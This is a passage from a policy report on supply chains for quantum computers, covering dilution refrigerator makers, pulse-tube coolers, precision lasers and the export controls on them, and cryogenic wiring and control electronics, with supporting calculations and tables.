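Narang and Levine also give the most detailed account of production, although Narang is a partner at a fund that invests in companies in the field, and both argue for more public support. By October 2025 Bluefors had shipped more than 1,500 refrigerators and was finishing about one a day. It had 50 assembly bays in Europe, and in 2024 it expanded its Syracuse plant to a capacity of 20 systems a year. If one a day means about 250 a year, Syracuse could supply about 8 percent of the total. A Finnish export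 ban would therefore stop most of the output of the world's largest maker.

Bluefors reported a lead time of six to nine months in that article. Vidal Bustamante and Burke give a matching average for the leading suppliers, but they cite the same article, so both figures come from one manufacturer. At one machine a day, that wait implies a queue of roughly 125 to 190 orders. Around 2019, when large companies had begun competing with physics departments for the equipment, MIT Technology Review reported waits of many months and sometimes a year or more. Waiting times seem to have shortened since then, even though demand has grown.

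Priority customers may wait less. In 2024 Bluefors delivered 18 fully wired systems to a Japanese national research institute in six weeks. Narang and Levine take this as proof that the company can raise output quickly when demand justifies it. But delivering 18 machines in six weeks is easier than taking the order and building them in that time, and at one a day Bluefors would finish about 30 in six weeks anyway.

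### The sale of the Oxford business

The second-largest maker has a new owner. In June 2025, Oxford Instruments announced that it had agreed to sell NanoScience, the division that made its refrigerators, to the US instrument company Quantum Design for £60 million in cash, of which up to £3 million depends on future revenue from large quantum systems (Oxford Instruments, 2025). Quantum Design announced on January 2, 2026, that it had completed the purchase, and renamed the business Quantum Design Oxford (Quantum Design, 2026).

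NanoScience's low profits help explain why so few firms compete. In its last full financial year it had revenue of about £59 million and an adjusted operating profit of £1 million, after a period when it was unprofitable. About £4 million of the costs charged to it will stay with Oxford Instruments, so it may be somewhat more profitable under its new owner. Even so, the sale price was only about one year's revenue. Oxford Instruments expected better growth and margins from its other businesses, and planned to return up to £50 million to its shareholders. NanoScience also sells magnets and other cooling equipment, so the figures don't isolate refrigerators, but they give no sign that the world's second-largest supplier could set prices freely.

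The sale also makes it less clear which government can withhold the machines. Exports from the Oxford site still need British approval where British controls apply, but the site's owner is now subject to US law as well. The US government has gained influence over the second-largest supplier without adopting any new export rule.

### Pulse-tube coolers and their parts

The supply of pulse-tube coolers to refrigerator makers is more concentrated than refrigerator making itself. Vidal Bustamante and Burke name only four makers of suitable coolers: the leader, Cryomech, in the United States; Sumitomo in Japan; TransMIT in Germany; and Lihan in China. Narang and Levine's longer list includes Sunpower and Air Liquide, but it seems to cover the wider cryocooler business. Sunpower, for example, is best known for Stirling coolers, which work at much higher temperatures.

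Bluefors (2023) announced in February 2023 that it would buy Cryomech, which was then owned by its employees. The deal closed a month later with the approval of the employee shareholders and of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks. According to Bluefors, the combined company had about 600 employees, a third of them in New York State, and revenue of more than €160 million. Bluefors soon began fitting a Cryomech model, the PT310, into its own refrigerators to improve their cooling, according to Physics World's *Bluefors launches its next generation gas handling system and control software*.

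Since Bluefors bought Cryomech, any rival that uses Cryomech coolers now buys a central part of its product from its largest competitor, which could favor its own orders in a shortage. A rival's main protection is to design its machines to take Sumitomo coolers as well. Bluefors, a Finnish company, now makes all its cryocoolers in Syracuse, New York, so the US government can license or refuse their export, even to Bluefors' own factories in Finland.

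The supply chain also depends on Japanese firms. Cryomech is the main supplier of the helium compressors that drive the coolers, but it relies on parts from Johnson Controls Hitachi. The US firm Copeland makes smaller compressors for ordinary refrigeration, but none for cryogenic use. The regenerators need special materials because most solids store very little heat below about 10 kelvin. Toshiba processes nearly all of one such material, holmium copper, and Japan's Konoshima Chemical is the only producer of two others. Vidal Bustamante and Burke found no American manufacturer of these materials.

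These dependencies limit what any ally can do alone. The United States could cut off the coolers that Finnish refrigerators need, but Japan could similarly cut off supplies to the American cooler plant, and a buyer refused by Cryomech could still turn to Sumitomo or Lihan. A government imposing controls would need agreement from Japan and from the countries where the refrigerators are built.

### What is hard to copy

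The heat exchangers are probably the hardest part to make well. Heat passes poorly between liquid helium and solid metal, especially at very low temperatures. For the same proportional difference in temperature, a surface at 10 millikelvin passes about one ten-thousandth of the heat it would pass at 100 millikelvin. The heat that needs to cross falls only a hundredfold, so the exchanger needs about 100 times the surface. Makers get this area by lining the channels with very fine silver powder fused into a sponge. The channels must also be wide enough that the thick, cold liquid doesn't heat itself by friction.

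Poor heat exchangers sharply reduce the cooling power. If the helium-3 reaches a 20-millikelvin mixing chamber at 40 millikelvin, the cooling power in the earlier example drops from 34 to about 20 microwatts. It drops to zero if the helium-3 arrives at nearly three times the chamber's temperature.

Dilution refrigerators are also hard to keep free of leaks, because the helium circuit runs from room-temperature pumps to the coldest point in the machine through dozens of joints between metals that shrink by different amounts as they cool. Superfluid helium-4, which flows without friction, can also escape through gaps too small for ordinary liquids. Some leaks appear only when the machine is cold, so fixing one can mean warming the machine, repairing it and cooling it again. Fu and colleagues warn that careless operation can release the helium-3, which is worth between $25,000 and $300,000 per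 refrigerator at the $2,500 to $3,000 per liter that Vidal Bustamante and Burke report.

Dry machines vibrate because pressure waves in the pulse-tube cooler shake the frame once or twice a second. The vibration generates electrical noise by moving cables and adds heat through friction at a stage that can remove only millionths of a watt. Designers therefore connect the cooler to the plates through flexible copper links and try to isolate the motor and hoses.

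Buyers also pay for reliability and service. Cooling a refrigerator from room temperature takes about 40 hours, which limits users to one test a week, according to ChinaTalk co-host Zachary Yerushalmi. If the machine fails halfway through, its owner loses days. An established maker can offer engineers who have seen the same fault many times, while a new one has to hire them from a shrinking pool. Helium physics, the field that used to train these engineers, has been in decline for decades. Yerushalmi thinks it takes decades to get good at building these machines.

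### What is easy to copy

The science, however, has been public since the 1960s. Textbooks describe the cycle, the properties of the mixture and the design of the exchangers. The pumps and valves come from ordinary industrial suppliers. Fu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a dilution refrigerator "can still be home-made in a lab with low temperature expertise," though this was usually unnecessary because anyone could buy one. Three of the five researchers were at Peking University, where physicists would soon have reason to reconsider building their own.

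The small number of firms is also weaker evidence than it might seem that the machines are hard to make. For most of the machine's history its only customers were physics laboratories, whose demand left little room for a fourth or fifth large producer, and Oxford's profits gave outsiders little reason to try. Once demand from quantum computing grew, new firms did enter, including Maybell, and Bluefors had gone from start-up to market leader in about 15 years. A government that cuts off foreign buyers also creates demand for new producers, because it gives makers in the buyers' countries a protected market.

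A home-made refrigerator is far from an industrial product. To make hundreds that perform alike, a manufacturer would need trained assemblers, a steady supply of pulse-tube coolers and a service network, which take much longer to build up. Large installations, such as the Bluefors platforms for more than 1,000 qubits, are even harder to make.

Unlike fuel and other consumables, refrigerators also keep working after the seller stops shipping. Narang and Levine warn that a supply disruption would halt US development of superconducting quantum computers within months. That seems too strong for laboratories that already own refrigerators, because the helium-3 stays in the loop and the laboratories can replace the qubit chip without replacing the refrigerator. A cutoff would stop them from expanding, but their existing refrigerators would fail only gradually, as compressors and pulse-tube coolers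 wore out and nobody would sell the parts to repair them.

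## Lasers for atom, ion and photonic machines

Machines that use atoms or ions as qubits need precision lasers to slow the atoms, control them and read the results. An atom absorbs light strongly only at certain wavelengths, so most of these jobs need a laser of one exact wavelength. Vidal Bustamante and Burke estimate that a single processor may need dozens of laser channels.

### The wavelengths of a rubidium machine

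QuEra and Pasqal build their machines around rubidium-87 atoms. At room temperature, a rubidium atom moves at about 290 meters per second. Each 780-nanometer photon it absorbs head-on slows it by about 6 millimeters per second, so stopping it takes about 50,000 photons and at least 3 milliseconds. Physicists tune the laser slightly below the frequency that the atom absorbs. An atom moving toward the beam meets the light waves at a higher rate, which raises their frequency to the one it absorbs, while an atom moving away absorbs very little. Beams from all sides therefore slow the atom whichever way it moves.

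The laser's frequency must be very exact. Rubidium's 780-nanometer transition is about 6 megahertz wide, and the light oscillates at 384 million megahertz, so a drift of one part in 60 million moves the laser off the transition. The laser's linewidth, the spread of frequencies it emits, must also be well below 6 megahertz. Atoms occasionally drop into a neighboring state that does not absorb the cooling light, and a second laser, about 6.6 gigahertz away in frequency, brings them back.

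Atoms can be trapped with a tightly focused laser beam, tuned far from any transition, that attracts each atom to its brightest point. Because the atom hardly absorbs this light, the laser's exact color matters much less than its power. A typical trap needs about 3 milliwatts, so 1,000 traps need about 3 watts at the atoms, and perhaps twice that from the laser because the optics lose some of the light.

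To connect two qubits, lasers lift an atom into a Rydberg state, in which its outer electron orbits so far out that the atom affects neighbors several micrometers away. Most rubidium machines do this with two lasers, at 420 and 1,013 nanometers, whose photon energies add up to that of one 297-nanometer photon. A single 297-nanometer laser would also work, but strong ultraviolet light is hard to make and handle. Noise in the two lasers directly causes errors, so laboratories stabilize them to a linewidth of around 1 kilohertz, about a thousand times narrower than cooling requires.

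| Job | Wavelength | Linewidth | Typical power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling and readout | 780 nm | Below 1 megahertz | Tens to hundreds of milliwatts |
| Trapping | Often 810 to 850 nm | Not critical | About 3 milliwatts per atom |
| Operations on one qubit | 795 nm, two matched beams | Beams must stay in step | Up to hundreds of milliwatts |
| Operations on two qubits | 420 nm and 1,013 nm | About 1 kilohertz | About 1 watt and 10 watts or more |

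At the end, the cooling light makes atoms in one state glow while the others stay dark, and a camera records the result.

Each element needs its own exact laser wavelengths. Ytterbium ions, for example, need 369 nanometers for cooling and 935 to recover stray ions. But builders can choose their atom partly by which lasers are available. IonQ and Quantinuum have moved from ytterbium to barium, whose main wavelengths are visible and easier to produce than ytterbium's ultraviolet. Photonic machines have more freedom because their lasers drive sources of single photons and do not have to match an atom. Many work near the wavelengths used in telephone and internet cables, for which a large industry already makes parts. Their difficulty is keeping the light waves in step throughout the circuit.

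### From seed laser to atom

Few lasers produce the right color, purity and power at once, so suppliers combine several devices in a chain. A small seed laser sets the color. An amplifier, often a glass fiber containing a rare-earth element such as erbium or ytterbium, raises the power while keeping the color. A frequency converter then passes the light through a crystal that merges pairs of photons into single photons of half the wavelength. Suppliers can make the 780-nanometer light used for rubidium atoms this way from 1,560-nanometer light, which is close to a standard telecom wavelength and for which good seed lasers and amplifiers already exist.

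An isolator stops reflected light from returning and disturbing the laser. Modulators switch the beam on and off and shift its frequency slightly. Electronics compare the light with a stable reference and correct any drift. China and Russia supply important materials for several of these parts.

Each wavelength usually needs its own chain of components. Vidal Bustamante and Burke report that individual components often cost tens of thousands of dollars, and that even a small system with several wavelengths can cost more than $1 million. The equipment to measure a laser's noise, reliability and lifetime can cost a start-up hundreds of thousands of dollars, which they give as one reason new suppliers struggle to prove their products.

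### Who makes the lasers

Germany's TOPTICA, Japan's Hamamatsu and a few specialized European firms dominate the market for stable, narrow-linewidth lasers. The United States has laser companies such as Coherent, IPG Photonics and Vescent, but Vidal Bustamante and Burke found none that supplies the full range of quantum-grade equipment at the volume and reliability that large machines would need. They add that even the leading products are bulky and better suited to laboratories than to continuous commercial use.

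Burke is chief product officer of Beacon Photonics, a start-up that develops chip-scale optical systems, and the study recommends federal money for such systems. Its account of American weakness therefore deserves some caution, but the buying habits of American laboratories support that account.

Many of them buy from PreciLasers (频准激光), a Shanghai company that a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded in 2017. Its draft stock-market prospectus, *招股说明书（申报稿）* (2025), lists as customers Harvard, MIT, Caltech, the universities of Colorado and Chicago, QuEra, and Stable Laser Systems, a Colorado firm that itself makes laser equipment. *Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain*, Elias Huber's 2025 commentary for the London defense think tank RUSI, puts the company's exports to Harvard alone at nearly 100 sets. If a processor needs dozens of channels, though, 100 lasers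 might equip only a few experiments.

The prospectus estimates, from QY Research data, that PreciLasers had 9.21 percent of the world market for quantum lasers in 2024 and 16.85 percent of China's. The company's revenue that year was 292 million yuan (about $41 million), including 75 million from semiconductor customers. Its quantum sales were therefore at most 217 million yuan, and if the 9.21 percent is right, the world market was no more than about $330 million. A market that small can support only a few specialized firms, regardless of government policy.

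PreciLasers offers nearly the same products as Western firms for less, according to Vidal Bustamante and Burke. American quantum executives told them that the company owed its rise to state subsidies, preferential government purchasing and fast development, possibly with some reverse engineering. The company holds official designations that can bring state support, but its accounts don't look like those of a firm selling at a loss. Its gross margin was between 65 and 70 percent in every period from 2022 to mid-2025. One-off items, where Chinese companies normally record many government grants, added only about 4 million yuan to a 2024 profit of 116 million. Low costs and a good product could explain these figures, but they don't rule out state help, since the margin is an average and high prices paid by Chinese state laboratories could support cheaper exports.

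The United States has imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, but research exemptions let universities and companies import components for quantum work, including these lasers, at little or no extra cost. PreciLasers also delivers amplifiers and frequency converters quickly and predictably, which Vidal Bustamante and Burke think has sped up adoption of its products.

China also depends on Western suppliers. PreciLasers advertises a high share of Chinese parts, but its main suppliers include the Shanghai subsidiaries of two American companies, Thorlabs and nLIGHT. According to PreciLasers, the German company TOPTICA still has a large part of the Chinese market, so Chinese laboratories have not had to give up German lasers.

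Investors expect much more from the company. Its shares began trading in Shanghai on August 18, 2026, and closed the first day at 1,152 yuan, more than six times the offer price, according to The Standard's *Precilasers Shanghai debut smashes records with 480000 yuan profit per allocation*. At that price, its roughly 40 million shares were worth about 46 billion yuan, or about 158 times its 2024 revenue. The offering raised 1.72 billion yuan. In its draft prospectus, the company had planned to spend 637 million yuan on production, more than twice its 2024 sales.

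### A dropped product and a delayed sale

Business decisions, as well as export controls, can cut off the supply of a laser. Vixar, in Minnesota, was once the only commercial American supplier of the tiny chip-based lasers that compact atomic clocks and some quantum sensors need. World demand was about 50,000 lasers a year, which roughly ten wafers could supply. The German lighting company Osram, now ams OSRAM, bought Vixar in 2018 and later dropped the quantum line to concentrate on lasers for consumer products such as smartphone face recognition, which sell in the hundreds of millions.

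Vidal Bustamante and Burke, drawing on interviews with quantum executives, say American production of such lasers has stopped repeatedly for the same reason. The case concerns sensors and clocks more than computers, but as larger customers such as AI data centers compete for laser production, other suppliers could make the same choice. A government could prevent this by guaranteeing orders, and the study suggests a federally supported production line at Sandia National Laboratories. That line would make only ten wafers a year, so it would need either an indefinite subsidy or other products to share the cost.

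Denmark's government deliberately intervened in the sale of the Danish company NKT Photonics, which PreciLasers counts among its main international competitors. Hamamatsu, a private Japanese company, agreed to buy NKT Photonics in 2022. Denmark refused permission in May 2023 under its law on foreign investments that could threaten national security or public order, even though Japan is a friendly country that also takes part in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Denmark approved the purchase after a new application, and Hamamatsu announced its completion on May 31, 2024.

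Denmark's refusal delayed a change of ownership but did not stop NKT from selling lasers. The refusal suggests that a government may treat a specialized laser maker as strategic even when the proposed owner is from an allied country. Once the deal closed, one group owned two of the few non-Chinese suppliers.

### Which export controls apply

The main control on lasers is entry 6A005 of the US control list. It follows the Wassenaar list, so the European Union and Japan have similar entries. The limits depend mostly on wavelength and power, regardless of what the laser is for. They also differ between fixed-wavelength lasers and "tunable" ones, which the list defines as able to cover a range spanning several laser transitions. The limits for continuous, single-mode beams in a rubidium machine are as follows.

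| Wavelength | License needed above, if tunable | License needed above, if fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 420 nm | 1 watt | 30 watts |
| 780 nm | 20 watts | 30 watts |
| 850 nm | 20 watts | 50 watts |
| 1,013 nm | 20 watts | 500 watts, if the linewidth is below 40 gigahertz |

Individual semiconductor lasers have a separate limit of 1.5 watts at these wavelengths. Most of the lasers in a present-day rubidium machine fall below all of these limits. The most likely exceptions are the two that drive operations on pairs of qubits. Whether they exceed a limit may depend on whether the maker uses a widely tunable laser or a fiber laser that can shift its color only slightly. The linewidth condition at 1,013 nanometers does not separate quantum lasers from others, because 40 gigahertz is about 40 million times broader than the kilohertz linewidth that a rubidium machine needs.

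No export control entry specifically covers lasers for quantum use. The closest is 4A906, the US entry for quantum computers, which dates from September 2024 and also covers control components "specially designed" for the computers it restricts. A laser system designed for one of those computers could fall under it, but a standard catalog laser would not. End-user controls are broader, and exporting even a weak American laser to a Chinese organization on the Entity List requires a license. But these controls generally don't apply to a German laser with little American content.

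China does not appear to restrict exports of these lasers. RUSI describes Chinese quantum controls as mostly limited to quantum cryptography and cryogenic components.

### Are lasers a chokepoint?

Few firms make quantum-grade lasers, and a buyer who needs high power at a particular wavelength may find only two or three. But the suppliers are spread across Germany, Japan, Denmark, the United States and China. To cut off Chinese laboratories, the other four governments would need matching controls with much lower power limits, and the Chinese supplier PreciLasers could still sell to those laboratories. In this respect, lasers are a weaker chokepoint than dilution refrigerators.

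Replacing a lost supplier also looks easier. Every rubidium-87 atom has the same transitions, so a laser from any maker works if it has the right color, linewidth and power. The buyer still has to realign the optics and adjust the electronics, but not redesign the qubit. Physics laboratories have built their own low-power diode lasers for decades. High-power systems with very low noise are harder, and a small company may lack the staff to build them. PreciLasers reached about 9 percent of the world market seven years after its founding, a rough guide to how long a country with good optics laboratories needs to create a competitive supplier.

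China could in principle withhold PreciLasers' products from Harvard or QuEra, but both could buy from TOPTICA, NKT or American firms instead, probably at higher prices and with some delay. That would hurt a company working to a deadline, but it would not stop the American program. Existing lasers, like existing refrigerators, would also keep working for some time.

Larger machines may need lasers that nobody yet sells. Just trapping 100,000 atoms would take about 300 watts at the atoms and perhaps 600 from the lasers. A builder could combine many lasers, each below the 50-watt limit, but would have to keep all of them running at once. Vidal Bustamante and Burke want federal research to raise the output of precision lasers from tens of watts toward a kilowatt, for both quantum computers and directed-energy weapons. A laser that powerful would probably need an export license under the existing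 rules, even if the buyer had no interest in weapons.

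## Cryogenic electronics and wiring

Superconducting qubits respond to microwaves instead of light, so their builders need few lasers but many cables, as well as electronics that work at very low temperatures. Silicon-spin machines have most of the same needs. The engineering is difficult because the qubit must receive a very weak signal and return an even weaker one, while everything warmer than the qubit produces noise.

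### The way down

Electronics in a room-temperature rack generate each microwave pulse. In the heat model from *Revisiting Thermal Scalability for Large-Scale Superconducting Quantum Systems* (Shresthamali, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a pulse that operates on one qubit enters the refrigerator with an average power of about 80 microwatts, and about a millionth of that reaches the qubit. The rest goes into attenuators, which are resistors that deliberately absorb most of the signal.

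The waste is deliberate because the cable also carries thermal noise. At 5 gigahertz, noise from a room-temperature source amounts to about 1,250 photons per second for each hertz of bandwidth, and the qubit can tolerate only a small fraction of one. An attenuator weakens pulse and noise equally, so the pulse has to start strong. It also adds noise of its own. Di Lonardo, Gemisis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Cryogenic Wiring for Microwave-frequency Millikelvin Quantum Processors*, give the noise that leaves it as

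S_out = S_in/A + (1 − 1/A) × S(T)

where A is the factor by which the attenuator reduces power and S(T) is the thermal noise at its own temperature. A common design puts a factor of 100 (20 decibels) at 4 kelvin, another at 100 millikelvin and a third at the mixing chamber. The noise then falls from 1,250 photons to about 29, then 0.4, then 0.004. Attenuators at 4 kelvin alone could never bring it below about 16, because they emit that much themselves.

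Spreading the attenuators out also protects the coldest stage, the mixing chamber. The attenuator at 4 kelvin absorbs nearly all of the 80 microwatts, leaving less than a microwatt for the next and about 8 billionths of a watt for the last. If all the attenuation happened at the mixing chamber, the heat during a pulse would be well above the roughly 30 microwatts that a large commercial refrigerator can remove there.

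Filters block frequencies that the qubit does not use, including infrared radiation from warmer parts, which breaks up the electron pairs that carry current in a superconductor. Many qubits have a second cable for the slow currents that tune their frequency, and this cable relies more on filters than on attenuators.

### The way back

To read a qubit, the electronics send a weak pulse down another attenuated line to a resonator, a small circuit beside the qubit. The resonator's frequency depends slightly on whether the qubit is in 0 or 1, so the phase of the returning pulse depends on the qubit's state. The returning pulse has a power of about a quadrillionth of a watt, or roughly 100 photons over a 375-nanosecond readout.

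The returning pulse first passes through a circulator, a junction with a magnet inside that lets microwaves travel around it in only one direction. The circulator sends the pulse on to the amplifiers and diverts noise coming back from them into a resistor. The pulse then reaches the parametric amplifier, a superconducting device on the same cold plate. This amplifier uses energy from a strong "pump" tone to multiply the signal's power by about 100. A superconducting cable, which conducts little heat, carries the signal up to a transistor amplifier at 4 kelvin, which multiplies its power by another 10,000. At room temperature, further amplifiers and a digitizer turn the signal into numbers, and a processor classifies the result as 0 or 1.

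Engineers express an amplifier's noise as a temperature. For a chain of amplifiers with noise temperatures T₁, T₂ and T₃ and power gains G₁ and G₂, the total noise, measured at the input, is

T = T₁ + T₂/G₁ + T₃/(G₁G₂)

Each amplifier after the first adds noise to an already amplified signal, so its noise matters less. The table uses assumed noise temperatures of 0.3 kelvin for the parametric amplifier, 1.5 kelvin for the transistor amplifier and 100 kelvin for an ordinary room-temperature amplifier.

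| First amplifier in the chain | Calculation | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric, then transistor | 0.3 + 1.5/100 | 0.315 kelvin |
| Transistor at 4 kelvin, then room temperature | 1.5 + 100/10,000 | 1.51 kelvin |
| Room temperature only | 100 | 100 kelvin |

In the first chain, doubling the transistor amplifier's noise raises the total only to 0.33 kelvin, while doubling the parametric amplifier's noise raises it to 0.615 kelvin. Later stages can't make up for a poor first stage or for signal lost before it, so designers keep the path between chip and amplifier short.

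Quantum mechanics adds about 0.14 kelvin of noise to a 6-gigahertz signal with any amplifier, which brings the first two totals to about 0.46 and 1.65 kelvin. Without a parametric amplifier, readout would therefore take about 3.6 times as long to reach the same certainty, or about 1,350 nanoseconds instead of 375. Shresthamali and colleagues allow 1,100 nanoseconds for a whole round of error correction, which includes other steps besides readout.

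### Cables against cooling power

Leading machines use about three control lines per qubit. China's 105-qubit Zuchongzhi 3.0 processor has 105 lines for the qubits, 182 for the couplers between them and 30 for readout, according to *A Control Line Multiplexing Framework for Scalable Quantum Computing* (2026). Each metal cable conducts heat from a warmer stage of the refrigerator to a colder one. The heat flow depends on the cable's material and is greater in thicker or shorter cables. Shresthamali and colleagues give these values per cable for a Bluefors XLD1000sl refrigerator.

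| Cable | Heat into the 4-kelvin stage | Heat into the mixing chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Stainless-steel coaxial | 822 microwatts | 14 nanowatts |
| High-density coaxial | 316 microwatts | 11 nanowatts |
| Flexible strip, silver | 644 microwatts | 12 nanowatts |
| Flexible strip, superconducting | Not used above 4 kelvin | 1.2 nanowatts |
| Optical fiber | 1.1 microwatts | 0.02 nanowatts |

Three high-density cables bring about 1 milliwatt of heat per qubit into the 4-kelvin stage. That stage has about 0.7 watts of spare cooling power, so the cables alone would allow roughly 700 qubits. Amplifiers add another 7 milliwatts per qubit if each one serves four qubits, because a transistor amplifier gives off about 8 milliwatts and the three copper wires that power it conduct another 20. Counting all heat sources, Shresthamali and colleagues estimate that the stage can support only about 80 qubits.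 For the same refrigerator, *Cryogenic Thermal Modeling of Microwave High Density Signaling* (2025) had estimated 200 in theory and 140 in practice. The copper wires account for most of the difference.

This limit is fairly easy to relax. Manganin, an ordinary resistance alloy, conducts far less heat than copper, and some transistor amplifiers have a low-power setting. Using both cuts the heat per amplifier from 28 milliwatts to 0.4. The low-power setting doubles the amplifier's noise to 3 kelvin, but this adds only 0.015 kelvin to the total noise if a good parametric amplifier comes first. The setting also lowers the amplifier's gain, so the chain needs another amplifier at 50 kelvin. In the model, the amplifiers for 10,000 qubits would then use about a fifth of the 4-kelvin cooling power of Bluefors' much larger KIDE platform. That cooling power is an estimate because Bluefors has not published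 measurements. Other limits would remain, including the heat from control cables at the colder stages.

Space is another constraint. Physics World reports that flexible cables from the Dutch firm Delft Circuits can give a Bluefors XLDsl refrigerator 1,536 lines, enough for about 500 qubits at three lines each. *Integration and Resource Estimation of Cryoelectronics for Superconducting Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers* (Kawabata, 2026) uses as a benchmark a machine that could break 2,048-bit RSA, with about 900,000 qubits spread over 90 refrigerators. At three lines per qubit, each refrigerator would need about 30,000 lines.

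Packing the lines closer together eventually spoils the signals. In Physical Review Letters, researchers at Bluefors (2026) calculated how much signal can leak from one line into its neighbor, a fault called crosstalk, before the qubits' operations suffer. They measured the leakage in twelve pairs of flexible printed lines and put it into the equations for two coupled qubits. For operations to succeed 99.99 percent of the time, the leaked power must stay below about one part in 20,000 for operations on a single qubit and about one part in 20 million for operations on a pair. Operations on pairs are more sensitive because the interaction between two qubits is weak by design, while the stray signal acts on the neighbor directly.

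With contacts 0.1 millimeters apart on the chip, the cable becomes the main source of crosstalk once its lines are closer than about 0.23 millimeters. At wider spacings, the main source is the part that fans the lines out to the chip. A square processor 30 millimeters wide, with all its lines entering at the edge, could hold just under 300 qubits at 99.9 percent accuracy for pairs of qubits. Connecting through the chip's underside or using several smaller chips would change that number, and the same method applies to those designs. Bluefors sells wiring, but the result doesn't obviously favor its products, since it also identifies the line spacing above which a better cable doesn't help.

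### Moving the electronics into the refrigerator

Several qubits can share one cable. In most experiments on pairs of qubits, the qubits have to take turns, which slows the computer. *A Control Line Multiplexing Framework for Scalable Quantum Computing*, however, demonstrates parallel operations by giving each its own frequency on the shared line.

A more ambitious approach generates the pulses inside the refrigerator. Cryo-CMOS chips are ordinary silicon chips designed to work at a few kelvin or below. They receive digital instructions over a few wires and produce the many analog signals close to the qubits. Superconducting control chips do a similar job with streams of tiny, identical voltage pulses and give off far less heat. The table shows the calculated heat for a refrigerator with 10,000 qubits.

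| Chip | Runs at | Demonstrated | Heat per qubit | Heat for 10,000 qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM cryo-CMOS controller | 4 kelvin | Operation on two qubits | 23 milliwatts | 230 watts |
| HRL cryo-CMOS controller (2026) | 4 kelvin | Error detection with silicon-spin qubits | Up to 190 milliwatts | 1,900 watts |
| Cryo-CMOS readout chip (2025) | A few kelvin | Readout only | 1.08 milliwatts | 11 watts |
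| Superconducting signal distributor | Millikelvin | One line feeding four qubits | 3.25 nanowatts | 33 microwatts |
| Shanghai superconducting controller (2026) | 10 millikelvin | Operations on one qubit | About 2.4 nanowatts | 24 microwatts |

Kawabata is the source for the IBM chip and the superconducting distributor, and *Pinball* (2025) cites the readout chip. Kawabata lists cooling powers at about 4 kelvin of 2 watts for the XLD1000sl, 24 watts for IBM's Goldeneye and 200 watts for Colossus, a giant refrigerator that the US laboratory Fermilab is developing. The IBM controller would overload all three at 10,000 qubits. It also gives off about 23 times as much heat at 4 kelvin as the three high-density cables it might replace. For now, cryo-CMOS saves space and connectors but gives off more heat.

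*A digitally controlled silicon quantum processing unit* (2026), from HRL Laboratories in California, describes the most complete system. The system's controller uses up to 3.5 watts for a chip that can hold 18 silicon-spin qubits, which gives the 190 milliwatts per qubit in the table, though a larger version could probably spread some of that power over more qubits. Two-qubit operations failed about 3 times in 1,000. The link between controller and qubits may matter as much as the controller. It is a superconducting ribbon about a centimeter wide with 296 lines, and it conducts less than 10 microwatts of heat from 4 kelvin to the mixing chamber.

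*A plug-and-play superconducting quantum controller at millikelvin temperatures* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest heat. The team, mostly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai, used a chip to drive a qubit at 10 millikelvin with 99.9 percent accuracy. The chip used 0.121 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per operation, or about 2.4 nanowatts at one operation every 50 nanoseconds. The team has not yet shown an operation on two qubits. Even at this low power, 10,000 such controllers would use most of the XLD1000sl's cooling power at the mixing chamber.

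Some cryogenic chips only route signals. *CryoCMOS RF multiplexer for superconducting qubit control, readout and flux biasing* (2026) describes a silicon switch that uses 0.2 nanowatts when idle and can connect one line to several qubits in turn. One-at-a-time access suits testing more than computing, since a working machine has to control many qubits at once.

Cold chips are hard to repair. Croot, Nowrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Technologies for Scalable Superconducting Quantum Computing*, point out that replacing a failed one means warming and recooling the refrigerator, while a technician can swap a room-temperature board without doing so. They consider custom room-temperature chips a serious alternative, mainly to reduce costs. Early machines built from laboratory instruments needed about $50,000 of electronics per qubit, and custom boards may have cut that by a factor of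 ten.

### Who makes the parts

Few companies specialize in cold components, and most of them are small. The table names well-known suppliers but is not complete.

| Part | Suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric amplifiers | Silent Waves (France), QuantWare (Netherlands); many laboratories make their own | Few sellers, many makers |
| Transistor amplifiers for 4 kelvin | Low Noise Factory (Sweden), Cosmic Microwave Technology (United States) | Low Noise Factory probably leads |
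| Circulators and isolators | Low Noise Factory, QuinStar (United States) | Few specialists |
| Superconducting and low-heat cables | Coax Co. and Keycom (Japan), Delft Circuits (Netherlands), Bluefors (Finland) | Several, with different designs |
| Cold wafer probers | Bluefors, FormFactor (United States) | Two main suppliers |

A cryogenic wafer prober tests all the chips on a wafer before the wafer is cut. Bluefors' machine works below 2 kelvin, so chipmakers can discard bad chips without cooling each one in a dilution refrigerator.

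There is little evidence on market share. Vidal Bustamante and Burke estimate shares for refrigerators but not for these parts, and say control electronics need further analysis. The case for Low Noise Factory's lead rests mostly on how often its amplifiers appear in published experiments. Shresthamali and colleagues, for example, use its models for every conventional transistor amplifier in their comparison. These experiments show what researchers buy and cite, which may differ from what large companies use in machines they do not describe publicly.

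Croot and colleagues give a plausible explanation for why there are so few firms. Component makers normally test between −40 and 85 °C, and cold testing needs expensive equipment and people who know both microwaves and cryogenics. Buyers also change their specifications so often that a supplier may not recover the cost of a design. Japan is trying to lower the barrier with shared test centers, including one at its national institute AIST, where suppliers could try out parts. QED-C's *Scaling quantum requires scaling control and readout electronics* describes a US program with federal funding in which the component makers Amphenol RF and XMA worked with Maybell and the quantum computer company Rigetti on wiring and connectors.

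Bluefors also increasingly sells other companies' cryogenic hardware along with its own. It installs Delft Circuits' cables in its refrigerators, and in November 2026 it began selling compact filters from YQuantum, a Swiss start-up (Bluefors, 2026). If Finland blocked an export, the buyer could therefore lose access to several companies' products at once, though it could still approach those companies directly.

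The allied control lists cover parametric amplifiers, cryo-CMOS chips and cold wafer probers, which differ in how hard they are to replace. Parametric amplifiers are made on the same kind of fabrication line as superconducting qubits, and Liu's team in Shanghai made its own. A good transistor amplifier is probably harder to replace, because it depends on a specialized semiconductor process that qubit laboratories do not normally have. Cold wafer probers have the fewest suppliers, but a laboratory without one can still test its chips a few at a time in an ordinary dilution refrigerator. That may be tolerable for a research group, but it may be a serious handicap for a manufacturer that needs to test thousands.

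## US controls on named buyers and investors, 2018 to 2026

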